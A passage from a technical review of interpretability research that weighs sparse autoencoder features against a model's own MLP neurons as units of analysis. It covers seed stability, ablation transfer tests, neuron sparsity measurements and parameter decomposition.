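The theory can also explain part of the disagreement between seeds. It predicts that common features are stable and rare ones aren't, so as dictionaries grow, the share of stable features can fall while their number rises. For example, 30% of 131,072 is about 39,000 features, while 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900. These figures come from different models and matching rules, but Paulo and Belrose likewise found lower agreement in larger dictionaries, and the features that fired most often tended to be shared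 by all nine. But they also found a significant number of orphans that fired more often than many shared features, which the theory doesn't obviously predict.

The three tests are evidence that the activations contain a repeatable set of features. They don't show that these features are the units of computation, because none of the tests involves editing a model.

### Whether matching features have the same effect

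Karl Li tested effects directly in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using vision models, which turn an image into one vector for each small patch. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, matched their features by decoder direction, and ablated each feature and its match separately. If δ is the change in the model's output from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

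ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over a set of new images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For instance, a match that produces the same change at half the size has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Pairs that pass when both cosines exceed 0.7 | Features whose matches pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% | 8% |
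| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 89% | 58% |

None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder. Shuffling the matches between trained SAEs also left no passing pairs. A pass is therefore good evidence that two training runs found something with the same effect.

The middle column uses nearly the same standard as Paulo and Belrose used for a shared feature, and up to 41% of such pairs failed. The reason is that two features can add similar directions on different patches, or at different strengths. Before the later layers run, the error between what the two features add is

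1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ measures how well their firings agree from patch to patch, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so it can reach 0.25 only if cρ is at least about 0.87. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if both features fire in exactly the same places. This formula predicted the outcome at the output correctly for about 99% of pairs.

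A feature might fail to match because the other SAE has split it. Li checked this by replacing the match with up to eight features from the second SAE, or with a weighted combination of all of them. Even in the most successful setting, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. So the two dictionaries divide the activations differently, and many of the unmatched features aren't just groupings of features in the other dictionary.

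This is the clearest evidence here against treating every feature in a dictionary as a unit of the model. It comes from vision models, though, and the SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, so more training might make them more similar. Even a feature that two SAEs share may not be a unit of the model. Two SAEs trained on the same data could both learn the "yellow" feature from the first section, and ablating it would have the same effect in both.

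### The case for the model's own neurons

A model has only one set of neurons, so using them as the units avoids having to choose a seed, dictionary size or sparsity penalty. Each neuron in an MLP layer contributes its activation times a fixed vector, and the layer's output is the sum of these contributions, plus a constant in some models. A description that includes all the neurons therefore has no reconstruction error.

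Neurons also have a special status because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, so rotating their coordinates would change what the layer computes. By contrast, we could usually rotate all the coordinates of the residual stream without changing the model's outputs, as long as we adjusted the weights that read from and write to it.

A part can be real without being informative. Letters are real parts of a sentence, but studying them one at a time wouldn't explain its grammar. The older objection to neurons was that they respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found that the direction of the Arabic-script feature had coefficients of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, none of which was an Arabic neuron. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at neurons would have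 missed the feature.

Superposition can explain why a neuron responds to several features, but it is not the only possible explanation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes the case where a model has no more interpretable directions than neurons, but those directions don't align with individual neurons. For example, if one neuron computes x + y and another computes x − y, each responds to both x and y, even though two neurons could represent them separately.

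In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find an early example in the vision model InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata says no later neuron recovers the car information from this combination, although researchers had thought that later neurons did.

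Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements. With the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things together. The result from the smaller versions is the strongest part of the argument because it tests the effect of reducing a network's size.

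For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

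Neurons aren't good units in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that principal components give more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons in AlexNet, another early vision model. The architectural problems that Cammarata describes might explain this result. Even so, the result shows that a unit built into a network can be a poor one for explaining that network.

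### Applying both tests to neurons

Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) followed with systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the neuron's firings by the role they play. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given only a description, a judging model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

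As a specificity test, this has the same weakness as ordinary detection scoring for SAE features, because random text rarely contains near misses. The account also focuses mainly on strong activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A second test links the description to the neuron's effect. The judging model used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token, and these values replaced the real ones. In the high-activation range, the simulated values undid 73% of the ablation damage that perfect descriptions could undo. For example, if ablating the neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and perfect descriptions could undo 0.08 of this, the actual descriptions would undo about 0.058. This test is more demanding than detection because a description must predict the firings that matter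 to the model's output to score well.

The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a sample of ten billion tokens. This is evidence that the descriptions also hold for text that wasn't used to write them.

Tigges and colleagues also report that the model uses few neurons at a time. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that they removed nothing from the shared expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, and the most efficient selection needs 12%.

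The same post measures how many neurons 23 models need per token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. These are the results for families without experts:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
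| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger, but the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still grows. The largest model needs 286,000 neurons across its 62 layers, or about 4,600 per layer. A complete account of one prediction would be very long even if every neuron had a clear meaning, which inneratom-ai does not test. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, because an explanation of one behaviour can leave out neurons that matter only for other aspects of the prediction.

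Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret what each neuron adds to the residual stream, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

That result bears on superposition because, if unrelated features shared a neuron, its output vector should often contain a bit of each. The "John" neuron, for example, has unrelated inputs but adds the same thing in both cases. But the result depends on the J-lens, since a concept that the tool can't read wouldn't count as a second concept.

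In ablation experiments, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. So a single neuron often isn't necessary for getting a fact right, and a single SAE feature may not be either when other features carry the same information.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, without training anything new. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore practical for some of the same purposes as SAE features. As with features, successful steering is only limited evidence that neurons are real parts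 of the model's computation.

### Discovered, useful or built in

People who think SAEs discover features can cite the features that recur across seeds, sizes and models, especially if ablating them has the same effect. They can treat the remaining features as rare atoms that training hasn't recovered, or as compounds of atoms. This view predicts that with better training and suitable budgets, dictionaries should converge, starting with the features that fire most often. It would be hard to defend if well-trained dictionaries with equally good reconstructions still differed in their common features.

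Paulo and Belrose instead describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations. On this view, disagreement between dictionaries isn't a failure, because researchers can choose whichever division helps them predict, detect or change a behaviour. This view also explains why orphans can be interpretable. But it undermines a hope some researchers had for safety, which was to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify statements such as "the model will never lie". If a dictionary is only one of many useful divisions, the absence of a deception feature from it proves very little about whether the model will lie.

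The case for neurons avoids having to choose a dictionary, but it covers only part of the model. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, and the stream has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that the right units may differ between parts of the model. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. If both had it, she argues, interference would cause too much noise, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Neurons could then be the right units for an MLP layer's computation, though an SAE might still be useful for the residual stream.

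Another option, called parameter decomposition, is to divide the model's weights instead of its activations. Each component of the weights can span several neurons or only part of one. A 2026 paper from Goodfire describes the approach, which requires that researchers be able to remove the unneeded components in any combination. The paper argues that this requirement should prevent feature splitting. In toy models, these methods have recovered mechanisms that researchers knew in advance. Linsefors notes that one such method, VPD, found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. That is some evidence against superposition there, though it leaves open whether the neurons or the components are the better units.
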